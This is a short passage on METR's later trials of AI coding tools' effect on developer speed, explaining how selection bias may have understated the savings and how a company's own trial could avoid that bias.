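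The 19% slowdown is also out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ranged from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both included no change.

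METR considered even these results unreliable, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely understated the saving. The pump maker could have the same problem if it lets staff choose which tasks enter its trial. It can reduce this risk by drawing the holdout group from all incoming work, before anyone has seen which tasks are tedious.
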